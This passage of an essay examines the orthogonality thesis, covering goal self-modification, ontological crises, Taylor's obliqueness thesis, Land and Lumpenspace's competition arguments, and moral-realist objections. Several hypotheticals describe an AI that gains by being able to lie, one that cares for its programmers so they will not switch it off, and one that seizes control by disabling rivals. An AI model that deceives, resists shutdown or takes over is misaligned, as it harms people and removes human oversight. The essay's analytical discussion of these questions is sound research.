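- **Storage costs:** part of a goal may take up more memory than it is worth. If that memory could produce ten more paperclips, and the part has a one-in-a-million chance of ever making a difference of 1,000 paperclips, a paperclip maximiser should delete it.

In all four cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. Gandhi used the same reasoning when he refused the pill, and it might lead him to take the pill if someone threatened to kill a million people unless he did.

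Miller and colleagues develop the signalling case into a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis. In their example, Alice can help or hinder an AI whose only goal is paperclips. Her help would gain the AI 100 paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 30 fewer. Once she has helped, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the AI gets nothing.

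Now suppose the AI first rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, and shows Alice the code. Paying her is now the better choice, so she believes the promise and helps. The AI ends up with 70 more paperclips than it would have had without the change, so by its original standard it should stop being a pure paperclip maximiser.

The example works only if other agents' behaviour matters to the AI and those agents can see at least part of its goals. Miller and colleagues argue that under those conditions, a more intelligent AI will better understand which changes to its goals would be worth making, so its final goals will come to depend on its intelligence.

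A single exception like this refutes the claim that the thesis holds in every environment, but not the claim that each pairing is possible in some environment. If the AI is so powerful that it needn't care what Alice does, it gains nothing by changing its goal, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies there. A hostile AI would also be most dangerous in that environment.

The counterexample also doesn't show that strange goals are especially hard to keep. The AI could have stayed a pure paperclip maximiser by going without Alice's help. An AI that wanted only to cure malaria might also have to give up some of its single-mindedness to win her trust.

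An optimist might still like the example, because the AI becomes more trustworthy. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser really starts caring about its programmers, and then about humanity, so that they won't switch it off. But honesty can be a disadvantage in bargaining. They describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and merely raid the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it will lose the castle half the time. An AI that everyone knows to be capable of lying will be raided every time. If a raid means a loss of 10 and the castle's destruction a loss of 100, the honest AI loses 50 on average and the AI known to be capable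 of lying loses 10.

A series of sensible bargains can also end badly. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies agree because peace would mean so many more thumbtacks, even though there may be no paperclips at all. After two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time, the paperclip maximiser hates the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by resolving never to accept a change it would have rejected under its original goal. If that goal had been human welfare, the same two bargains could have turned it against human welfare.

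### Reinterpreting a goal

Gandhi can refuse the pill because he knows what murder is. If an agent's concepts change, it may be unclear what keeping its goal would mean. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its picture of what exists, has changed. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then discovers there is no heaven.

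Most cases would be less drastic. Suppose a machine's goal is to save as many people as possible, and it formed its idea of a person in a world where everyone had one body. It then learns that a computer can run a human mind. In a fire, it can save either ten hospital patients or a computer running a thousand identical copies of one mind. It should save the patients if identical copies count as one person, but the computer if each copy counts separately. Both rules give the same answer in every case the machine had met before, so it can't use its old goal to choose between them.

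One way to carry a goal over is to translate each new description of the world into the old terms and score the translation:

*V*new(*x*) = *V*old(*f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the translation. The two rules about copies are two different choices of *f*. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the problem, doubts that it has a satisfactory solution. Paperclips, she suggests in *the obliqueness thesis*, are most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence, and a much more intelligent mind would find them an unnatural way to divide up the world. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, similarly argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

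People often cope quite well with such changes, though someone who stops believing in God may change their whole life. Physics students who learn that a table is mostly empty space can still recognise a table, and a superintelligence could presumably still recognise a paperclip. But a maximiser would not stay with ordinary paperclips. It would look for whatever counted as a paperclip and took the fewest resources to make, which might be far too small to hold paper. What it made would then depend on exactly how "paperclip" was defined.

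The difficulty of interpreting a goal's terms probably counts against the strong version less than it first appears to. In Yudkowsky's test, the agent that aliens pay to make paperclips also has to work out what counts as a paperclip, though it could ask the aliens. The problem is worse for kindness, because "person" and "welfare" are much vaguer than "paperclip".

### The obliqueness thesis

Reinterpretation is one of several reasons Taylor gives for thinking that values and intelligence are "oblique", meaning that intelligence tends to change an agent's values without fully determining them. If the two were orthogonal, an agent could become more intelligent without any tendency for its values to change, and if they were what she calls "diagonal", the values of increasingly intelligent agents would converge to a single point.

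Another of her reasons is that intelligent agents tend to become more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three cents less. An agent clever enough to notice this would probably revise its preferences. This links intelligence to values, but it affects only how preferences fit together, so a perfectly consistent agent can still want tea, paperclips or revenge.

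Taylor also argues that there is no sharp line between what an agent believes and what it values. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit bad. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and for whom getting wet is 10 units bad, expects to lose 2 units without an umbrella. So does someone who thinks the chance is 40% but minds getting wet half as much. Both will take an umbrella, so their choice doesn't show which of them thinks rain is more likely and which minds it more. Taylor shows that, in general, if you raise the probability of some circumstances and reduce the stakes in them by the same factor, the agent will make the same choices. Since intelligence obviously affects beliefs, she infers that it probably affects values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that part of what an agent believes is also independent of its intelligence.

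Her model of an oblique mind is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which computer programs bet on statements, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so their probabilities can end up almost anywhere. These probabilities still change as the market makes them consistent with everything else. If values behave the same way, more thinking will keep changing an agent's values, and two equally intelligent agents may still end up with different ones.

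If Taylor is right, the strong version is false and the independence version probably is too, but it is hard to say how far off they are. She guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that values are only three degrees from being diagonal, and admits she isn't sure what question this answers. Without a way to measure the angle, her thesis is little help in predicting what a particular machine will want.

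Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, was the first to reply to *The Obliqueness Thesis*. He argued that alignment matters as much as ever, provided that superintelligences end up with different values, only some of which match ours. He added that Yudkowsky had expected similar complications and had proposed giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought further. Taylor answered that people have less influence than this assumes. She believes that a superintelligence could not have the values humans have now, because becoming superintelligent would change those values. She therefore rejects much of the usual case for alignment research, but writes that obliqueness does not imply that superintelligences will be morally good.

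### Evolved values and built ones

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen goes further than Taylor in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026. He argues that in living things, knowledge and values evolved together and cannot be separated. An organism has to keep itself alive, and natural selection has given it internal checks that reject bad choices before they can kill it. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness often means poison. Perception works similarly. A bat's echolocation picks out insects to catch and obstacles to avoid, rather than producing a neutral map of the night.

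This account is plausible for animals but not very reassuring, because the values that evolved alongside their intelligence were those that helped them survive and reproduce. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he attributes wars and coups to the instinct for dominance it produced.

To extend the argument to machines, he relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possibilities are worth considering. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in

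30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

different ways, and no computer could examine them all. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent system needs values to tell it what is relevant, and that language models avoid the frame problem because they have absorbed such values from human writing. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, there is no chance that it will suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

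The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant, but that sense doesn't have to be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10^88 games. They can learn which positions tend to lead to a win, and they use this knowledge only to win. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to more paperclips.

Heylighen objects that the real world is much more open than chess. To remove everything that might get in its way, he argues, a paperclip maximiser would have to consider termites, meteorites, software bugs and an endless list of other obstacles. But it wouldn't have to remove every obstacle to be dangerous. Construction companies kill ants when they build roads, even though they don't anticipate everything that could go wrong.

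Heylighen's account of language models is more convincing. They learn facts and values from the same text, so it may be misleading to think of their intelligence as built first and given a goal later. But he also distinguishes the "inherent values" of organisms from the "acquired preferences" of AI, which come from writers, developers and users. If so, a developer with different texts and feedback could presumably give a machine different preferences, which seems to support the constructibility version rather than refute it. His argument gives some reason to expect good behaviour from systems that learn from mostly decent writing, and this counts against the default-misalignment claim.

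### Which way do goals drift?

Goals that change as intelligence grows might change for the worse. An optimist who thinks today's AI systems are already kind should hope that the goal-stability claim is true, because then those systems could stay kind. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), the usual lesson of that claim is that people need to know how to specify friendliness as a goal. Specifying the right goal isn't enough if goals drift.

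Suppose that every time a superintelligent system redesigns itself, a kind one has probability *a* of becoming unkind, and an unkind one has probability *b* of becoming kind. After enough redesigns, the proportion of kind systems will approach

*b* / (*a* + *b*),

whatever it was at the start. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 1%, the proportion will approach one in six. Even if every system began kind, only about 41% would be kind after 20 redesigns. Swapping the two numbers would make the eventual proportion five in six. Evidence that goals drift shows only that *a* or *b* is above zero, and the optimist needs *b* to be much larger than *a*.

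Experiments on language models give a small example of goals drifting in an unwelcome direction. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave models a simulated task in which they had to maximise profit for 15 steps and then minimise emissions for ten, under pressure to do the opposite in each phase. Models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely, so those that failed to switch kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts was good at switching, which suggests that reasoning may help. However, these goals came from instructions, and a model that loses track of its instructions hasn't necessarily changed its final goal.

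Writers who doubt that final goals stay fixed rarely claim that they will drift towards kindness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that goals which favour intelligence have an advantage, but that this gives "no guarantee of human compatibility". Heylighen considers present language models essentially helpful, yet he warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. Agents that spread whether or not they are useful to people could evolve their own values, and might start competing with us for electricity. An optimist who relies on drift therefore needs a further reason to expect it to favour people, such as competition that rewards good goals or an AI's ability to discover what is right.

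## Which version do Nick Land and his followers attack?

Nick Land thinks that as intelligence grows, goals shift towards wanting more intelligence. He set out this view in short blog posts in the 2010s, and sometimes went as far as denying the possibility version. A follower who restated the argument in 2026 accepts that version and relies on competition instead, but neither of them expects kindness to result.

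### Means that become ends

Land starts from an idea his opponents share. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed "basic AI drives", including self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. In a post called "Against Orthogonality", Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so a mind has nothing else to want. As evidence, he says that every final goal in nature began as a means and then outgrew its original use. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, grants that this may be true even of love, honour and justice, which perhaps exist only because they helped social mammals pass on their genes.

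For living things, Land's claim is true almost by definition. Evolution keeps whatever helps an animal to reproduce, so any goal it produces will have started as a means of reproducing. We can infer little from this about a machine whose goal comes from a programmer. Humans have also come to want many different means for their own sake, including sugar, revenge, music and the good opinion of their neighbours. If a machine's goals formed in the same way, it might end up wanting anything that had once been useful to it, such as money or steel.

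Land therefore needs a reason why intelligence in particular should become the final goal. In "Stupid Monsters" he argues that an advanced intelligence has to act on itself, deciding what to think about and how to think better, so it will examine its goals too. He can't believe that a mind capable of this would stay devoted to paperclips. He gives two examples of failure to control a mind's goals from outside. Evolution didn't make humans care about maximising their genes, and Moses didn't get people to keep his commandments in the long run.

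These failures are weak evidence that nobody could succeed. In *book review xenosystems*, a sympathetic review of a book of Land's posts, Jessica Taylor (2024) notes that Yudkowsky uses the same failure of evolution to argue that alignment is difficult. She doesn't think Land has shown that a superintelligence with a fixed goal is impossible, but she doubts that anyone could reliably build a stable paperclip maximiser. If she is right, Land has a better case against the constructibility version than against the possibility version.

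In another post, "More thought", Land writes that intelligence "has to be a value for itself" to become anything at all, and compares this to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. He is right that a system which never chose to think wouldn't get very clever, but a system could choose to think because thinking helps it make paperclips.

A toy example shows how far this can go. Suppose a machine has 30 years, and in each year it can either double its capacity or use all of its capacity to make paperclips. It starts with one unit of capacity, and each unit can make a million paperclips a year. If it spends the first *k* years growing, it will end up with

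2^*k* × (30 − *k*) million paperclips,

which is largest when *k* is 28 or 29. So for at least 28 years, the machine does exactly what it would do if it wanted capacity for its own sake. With a longer deadline it would spend even more of its time growing.

Taylor similarly thinks that a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser would agree on almost everything for perhaps a million years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would differ over what the probes eventually built, which might be a utopia or paperclips.

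### Gandhi's other pill

Taylor considers "Will-to-Think" probably Land's best post on the subject. In it, Land complains that the story of Gandhi and the murder pill is too easy, because Gandhi knows what the pill will do. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values. Gandhi can't predict the changes, because he would need the pill's help to think them through. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and answers no. He argues that someone who refuses the pill for a reason is already relying on thought, so only the person who takes it can think their position through without undermining it.

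This choice is hard, but less forced than Land makes it look. As a commenter on Taylor's review pointed out, Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values, or first try to work out what it would mean to preserve them. He can also rely on thought without wanting as much of it as possible, just as a person can use arithmetic to work out that they have enough money.

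The pill would also make Gandhi himself more intelligent, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence makes something else more intelligent. Gandhi might trust his own future judgement but still be wary of a stranger who had taken the pill.

Land concludes, "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." The Pythia was the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi, and Land uses the name for a superintelligence. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Everyone who flies off a small island has to go through its only airport, but that doesn't make the airport what they really want.

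Land predicts that minds will come to seek intelligence, and he judges this to be good. In "Intelligence and the Good" he writes that even a dim and confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good in itself. The two claims are separate, since a person could accept the prediction and dread it, or could love intelligence and expect a paperclip maximiser to win. Land correctly points out that his prediction could be true even if it means humanity is doomed, but its truth wouldn't show that the outcome is good.

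Pollack accepts much of Land's forecast for the sake of argument but rejects his judgement. He writes that if nature contains no higher purposes, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land uses "Monkey Business", the title of one of his posts, to mean merely human concerns, and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys".

### The argument from competition

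The 2026 restatement, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, is by Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who has also published a collection of Land's posts on orthogonality. He grants that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence needn't be friendly, but he denies that an intelligence which keeps improving itself will stay tied to a crude goal it picked up in training. He argues that agents with such goals will lose to agents that aim at intelligence directly.

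According to the post, a paperclip maximiser that hoped to dominate the world would have to do all of these things:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to beat everyone else
- keep a coherent idea of a paperclip while its picture of the world changes
- go on wanting paperclips after it finds out that it acquired the goal by accident
- refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable
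- defend itself against rivals that seek power directly

Lumpenspace compares the burden of all this to a tax. But every competitor has to learn physics and fend off rivals. An agent that wants intelligence also has to interpret its goal, since it must decide whether a larger memory, a faster chip or a better theory counts as more intelligence. The paperclip maximiser can put off most of this interpretation. While it is growing, it only needs to remember that it must eventually decide what a paperclip is.

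Refusing useful changes might be a bigger disadvantage. If the best design for a mind turned out to be one that couldn't keep paperclips as its goal, the maximiser would have to use a worse one. How much this matters depends on whether the disadvantage grows with the agent. Suppose two agents multiply their capacity every year, and the maximiser's multiplier is always 1% smaller than its rival's. After 100 years it would have about 37% of its rival's capacity, and after 500 years less than 1%. If the goal instead required a fixed amount of extra thinking each year, the burden would become negligible as the agent grew. The post argues that the disadvantage isn't zero but doesn't estimate it.

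Lumpenspace anticipates the reply that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power as means to making paperclips. He says this shows only how such an agent can behave, not whether its motives would survive long competition and self-examination. That is fair, but competition rewards agents for what they do, so it can't favour either a paperclip maximiser or an agent that loves intelligence as long as both do the same things equally well.

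It is also uncertain how strongly competition rewards intelligence. Lumpenspace argues that intelligence helps an animal in every environment, whereas a claw helps in only one kind. One commenter replied that ants are enormously successful without intelligence, and that small, simple AI agents that copied themselves quickly and stole one another's tricks might outcompete very clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

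Another commenter pointed out that thinking uses energy, so evolution gets rid of intelligence that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify the energy it uses. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it attaches itself to a rock, then breaks down most of the nervous system it used for swimming. The commenter suggested that the eventual winners might be like locusts, just clever enough to spread between the stars and eat whatever they found there. Defenders of the post replied that intelligence brings in resources as well as using them up, and that humans, the cleverest animals on Earth, have abilities that no other animal has. Their reply gives a good reason to expect the most powerful agents to be intelligent, but a much weaker reason to expect them to want intelligence for its own sake.

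### Rockets and sushi

Humans are Lumpenspace's main example of goals that grew with intelligence. We invented birth control, built monasteries, and came to care about abstract mathematics and people who exist only in novels. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider, he writes, would not guess that creatures designed to hoard calories and attract mates had built it. A critic could say that rockets are just a primate's urge to show off, misfiring in a technological society. Lumpenspace replies that this is his point, because an urge to explore the next valley has turned into a project to map the oldest light in the universe. He thinks it would be strange if a mind far more intelligent than ours kept a goal like making paperclips unchanged.

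This is decent evidence that an intelligent animal doesn't keep following its evolved urges literally. But human goals have diverged. A monk, a mathematician and someone who ruins their life over chess pursue different things, and most people have not made intelligence their highest goal. This fits Taylor's obliqueness thesis better than Land's view. Humans also started with many competing urges, which left plenty of room for their goals to change. A machine that starts with a single goal might have less room.

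Lumpenspace defended his view in a 2026 podcast, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Liron Shapira offered the sushi chef Jiro Ono as a counterexample, since Jiro seems very intelligent and just wants to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace answered that the more intelligent people are, the less they waste their abilities. He couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann aiming to be the world's best sudoku player. Shapira agreed that there is some correlation. If it extended to machines, it would count against the independence version, but it wouldn't rule out a superintelligence that just wants to make perfect sushi.

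Lumpenspace also said that improving yourself changes your goals, and asked what the point would be otherwise. Shapira replied that the point is to get better at achieving the goals you have. If all he wanted was a billion-dollar mansion, he said, he would make himself a better businessman than Jeff Bezos and still want the mansion.

### If one system wins

Competition can shape goals only while there are competitors, so a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then disable everyone else. Lumpenspace accepts that this is the crux. He replies that ruling the world is "not a retirement plan", because the winner would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage the solar system and police its own descendants.

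That gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but only as a means. Shapira suggested that such an empire might post intelligent guards along its borders and study how to fight the nearest aliens, while the middle contained only dumb copies of itself. A more serious difficulty is that copies that lost interest in the goal might outgrow those that still pursue it and bring competition back. But a machine that can check each copy against the original has a way to prevent this that animals lack.

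The post adds that the machine in the story is contradictory, because it is thoughtful enough to conquer the world yet doesn't notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and not care, just as parents who learn why evolution made them love their children seldom love them any less.

Lumpenspace told Shapira that four or five AI labs are progressing at about the same pace, which makes a single winner less likely. The post nonetheless concedes that his view would be "much less comforting" if one machine locked in a crude goal before competition could act. It also lists other findings that would count against him:

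- AI models keep their literal training goals even when their concepts change a great deal.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with.
- Agents that aim at intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals.
- Reflection tends to leave narrow goals alone, in people or in machines.

To his credit, he says which findings would change his mind. All of them would be about how real systems behave, so they aren't needed to establish the possibility version, which he already accepts.

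### Is the target really the strong version?

Several readers of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubted that it attacks the strong version. One argued that Yudkowsky's claim is about designing a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not about growing minds in a competitive environment, where some goals are obviously more likely to emerge than others. Arbital supports this reading, since it says the thesis isn't meant to be true of "every way of constructing agents". Taylor defended the post, pointing out that it accepts the weak version and that Yudkowsky does distinguish a stronger one.

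The readers are mostly right, because losing a competition is different from being inefficient. Suppose two companies each make a 10% profit every year. One reinvests everything, and the other gives a fifth of its profits to charity and grows at 8%. After 50 years the first company is about two and a half times as large, but the second has still been perfectly efficient at giving money away. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might fall behind because it spends some of its resources on paperclips, and the strong version could still be true.

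Part of the argument does bear on the strong version. Yudkowsky's test compares a paperclip maximiser with an agent that makes paperclips only for pay. The paid agent can accept improvements that would make a maximiser stop wanting paperclips. If wanting paperclips for their own sake always meant that an agent rejected better designs for itself, the strong version would be false. Lumpenspace suggests that this is the case but doesn't show it.

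Another reader noticed that Land describes his target in two ways. He begins the post by attacking the claim that a self-improving intelligence "should be expected" to keep a crude goal, which is a forecast. In a note he added later, he attacks the claim that such an intelligence can keep one, which is about possibility.

Lumpenspace made a similar switch in the debate. When Shapira asked about a program that plans towards whatever goal you give it, he said that such an agent "will not exist", because superhuman intelligence and a fixed goal are incompatible. That sounds like Land's strongest claims. Later he said that a superintelligence could have an uninteresting goal, but that agents which wanted intelligence would outcompete it. This second claim is the one he defends in the post. If it were true, the independence version would be false, because you could infer a lot about what a surviving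 system wanted from the fact that it was highly intelligent.

The post also misdescribes what pessimists must assume. It says that arguments for doom usually require real systems to become extremely capable while keeping "completely stupid goals", but the goals need only be bad for people. A superintelligence that took the Sun's whole output to power its thoughts would be disastrous for us, however interesting the thoughts were.

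### Valuable to whom?

Lumpenspace told Shapira that he is on "Team Intelligence" and doesn't care much about thermodynamics, which separates him from Verdon. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he put the chance that nothing of value will exist close to zero. He said the chance that no biological humans will exist might be close to 30%, and that this would probably happen within two generations. He didn't count this as a loss. He said that people would be "superseded" rather than eliminated, and that we share very little of what he values about humanity with monkeys.

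Shapira thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050, which is closer to the other man's estimate than their difference in mood suggests.

Shapira suggested that Lumpenspace must think intelligence bends towards morality, and Lumpenspace said no seven times. He expects only that a superintelligence won't have boring goals. It might fill the universe with things that look horrible to us but that a higher intelligence could understand. He compared us to *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans that lived millions of years ago and would have found a modern city terrifying. He is very glad that it didn't align us with its values. Shapira thought at least a fifth of all humans who have ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole if someone described it to them fully, while Lumpenspace thought most of them would be horrified.

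The comparison is persuasive because modern people are judging the result by modern values. Any winner could approve of its own victory in this way. If a paperclip maximiser replaced us, it would judge by its own values that our failure to align it was good.

When a commenter on his post asked Lumpenspace what he meant by "value", he answered, with a smile, that it meant the most intelligent agent available would judge that there were interesting things around. By that definition, a universe of paperclips would be full of value if the most intelligent agent in it loved paperclips. His confidence that value will survive therefore depends on his forecast that no such agent will win the competition.

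The post responds more carefully to the worry that value is fragile. It largely concedes that human values are fragile, if "human values" means the exact continuation of what people value today. It is less willing to accept that all value is fragile, and it suggests that minds other than ours could produce understanding and beauty. It argues that a universe without humans at its centre needn't be a "valueless void".

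That could well be true, and Shapira partly agrees. He would accept digital successors, such as minds copied from human brains, and doesn't insist that they carry his genes. He objects to approving in advance of whatever takes over, because it might be more like a cancer than a descendant. The two men disagree more about whether taking over is enough to make machines worthy successors than about whether machines could be worthy successors at all.

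Land's forecast makes it harder to believe that superintelligence will be benevolent by default. He expects every superintelligence to come to want intelligence above all else. If he is right, superintelligences will converge on a final goal, as some optimists expect, but that goal will be intelligence rather than kindness. They will also want matter and energy to think with, and people need both to live.

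Lumpenspace told a commenter that he wasn't arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely. He thinks most of the near-term risk probably comes from powerful but unreflective systems, which could cause enormous damage if they had access to laboratories, hacking tools and money. Apart from a pause in AI development, he considers today's attempts at alignment the largest risk factor for a hostile or boring future, especially if all the big labs repeat them.

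All this may encourage someone who wants the universe to contain as much intelligence as possible, but not someone who hopes her grandchildren will be alive and well in 2100. There may be a 30% chance that no biological humans will be left by around then, and her grandchildren wouldn't benefit from being replaced by something interesting.

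## Which version does the argument from moral knowledge attack?

Many optimists have a friendlier idea than Land's, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it. The thought is much older than AI. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. For machines, the argument has five steps:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
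2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. Discovering them will give the agent some motive to act on them.
4. That motive will outweigh its other motives.
5. What the moral truths require is good for people.

Philosophers call the first step moral realism, and the third is a form of moral internalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

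### A guarantee or a tendency

The argument guarantees a good superintelligence only if steps 2 to 4 hold for every possible mind above some level of intelligence. For a tendency toward good values, it would be enough if more intelligent agents discovered moral truths more often, or acted on them more often. Such a tendency might not even require moral realism. Suppose there are no moral truths, but people who can vividly imagine life as a slave nearly always come to oppose slavery. Better imagination would then change people's values in a direction most of us welcome.

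A critic of the orthogonality thesis might therefore be making any of these claims:

| What the critic claims | What it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Every possible superintelligence discovers the moral truths and obeys them. | Possibility, weak and strong versions, and the constructibility version if anyone can build a superintelligence |
| A mind can ignore the moral truths, but only if it has a defect that also makes it a worse planner. | Strong version |
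| Immoral superintelligences are possible, but no method available to humans would produce one. | Constructibility version |
| The more intelligent a system is, the likelier it is to discover the moral truths and obey them. | Independence version |
| Most superintelligent systems will obey the moral truths, and this will be good for people. | Default-misalignment claim |

Only the last claim is about what is good for people. A proof of the first four would refute Bostrom's thesis even if the moral truths required human extinction.

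If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 33% chance. To be 95% confident in the argument, they would need about 99% confidence in every step. And if moral realism is false, it is false for every machine, so the argument would fail for a second superintelligence too.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

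Bostrom can reject the argument without denying moral realism. An intelligent agent that never acquired moral beliefs would be a counterexample to step 2, and one whose other desires outweighed its moral beliefs would be a counterexample to step 4.

Bostrom also considers a case much more favourable to the optimist, in which moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them has to act on them. He argues that the thesis could still be true, because an agent might be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Someone born deaf can learn the physics of sound and help design an excellent concert hall. Similarly, a machine might predict very accurately which actions people will call cruel, and use this to avoid getting caught, without understanding cruelty in the way that makes people recoil.

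Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Suppose that on Monday he books a very painful operation for Tuesday instead of a mildly painful one for Wednesday. He has the facts right. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

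Parfit thought this preference was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to choose agony. He was arguing against the view that being rational just means consistently pursuing whatever you want. If he was right, a skilled planner could have irrational preferences, and more skill at planning wouldn't necessarily remove them. A moral realist can therefore agree with Bostrom that a paperclip maximiser could be intelligent, while holding that it would be making a terrible mistake about what is worth wanting and might never correct it.

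The man's preferences are inconsistent over time. On Monday he would pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. A clever person in his position might notice this conflict and try to resolve it. But a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so it has no such conflict.

Dung argues that people misunderstand internalism if they take it to show that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Many internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong must have some motive not to do it, and a superintelligence would presumably know which actions are wrong. Their opponents point to amoralists, people who might teach ethics brilliantly but feel no inclination to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine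 moral judgement. So if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that it had not been sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A machine might not be psychologically normal, and its other motives might outweigh its moral motivation.

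The view that Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism" contradicts the possibility version outright. It holds that what is right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it. According to the article, this is not what modern philosophers usually mean by internalism. Someone who held this view could say that a paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand morality, even if it can predict everything people will say on the subject and is intelligent enough to enclose stars to collect their energy. That reply would save the view, but it would not make the machine any less dangerous.

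*Against Coercion* (2026) has a similar gap. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whatever its designers want. This might be right, but an optimist also needs a reason to think a superintelligence will be a genuine moral agent, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the usual case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the premises can't be combined.

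They argue that a machine would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could also ask whether its ends were worth pursuing, as people do.

They illustrate the difference with an adult who plays chess with a small child and lets the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. They also compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may give up a battle to win the war. But the adult cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began, and the general still wants to win the war. Each has dropped an instrumental goal to get something they already wanted, and a paperclip maximiser could do that too.

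Another of their examples is a superhuman program that plays Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to think of bribing its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but never to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the machine some of these thoughts and not others. They list four explanations for why a generally intelligent machine might keep a bad goal, and doubt all of them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers each in turn:

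1. The machine can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything that people can.
2. It can reflect on them, but doesn't. He thinks it will sometimes do so. It will certainly think about its instrumental goals, but how often it questions its final goals is an open question and may depend on its design.
3. It reflects on its final goals, but never revises them. He thinks revisions will be rare, because the machine will use its present goal to judge any replacement. It might still give in to a bribe or a threat. He imagines a more powerful AI that offers a paperclip maximiser a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it will devote itself to preserving ecosystems, and otherwise promises to destroy it along with every paperclip in reach.
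4. It revises its goals, but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

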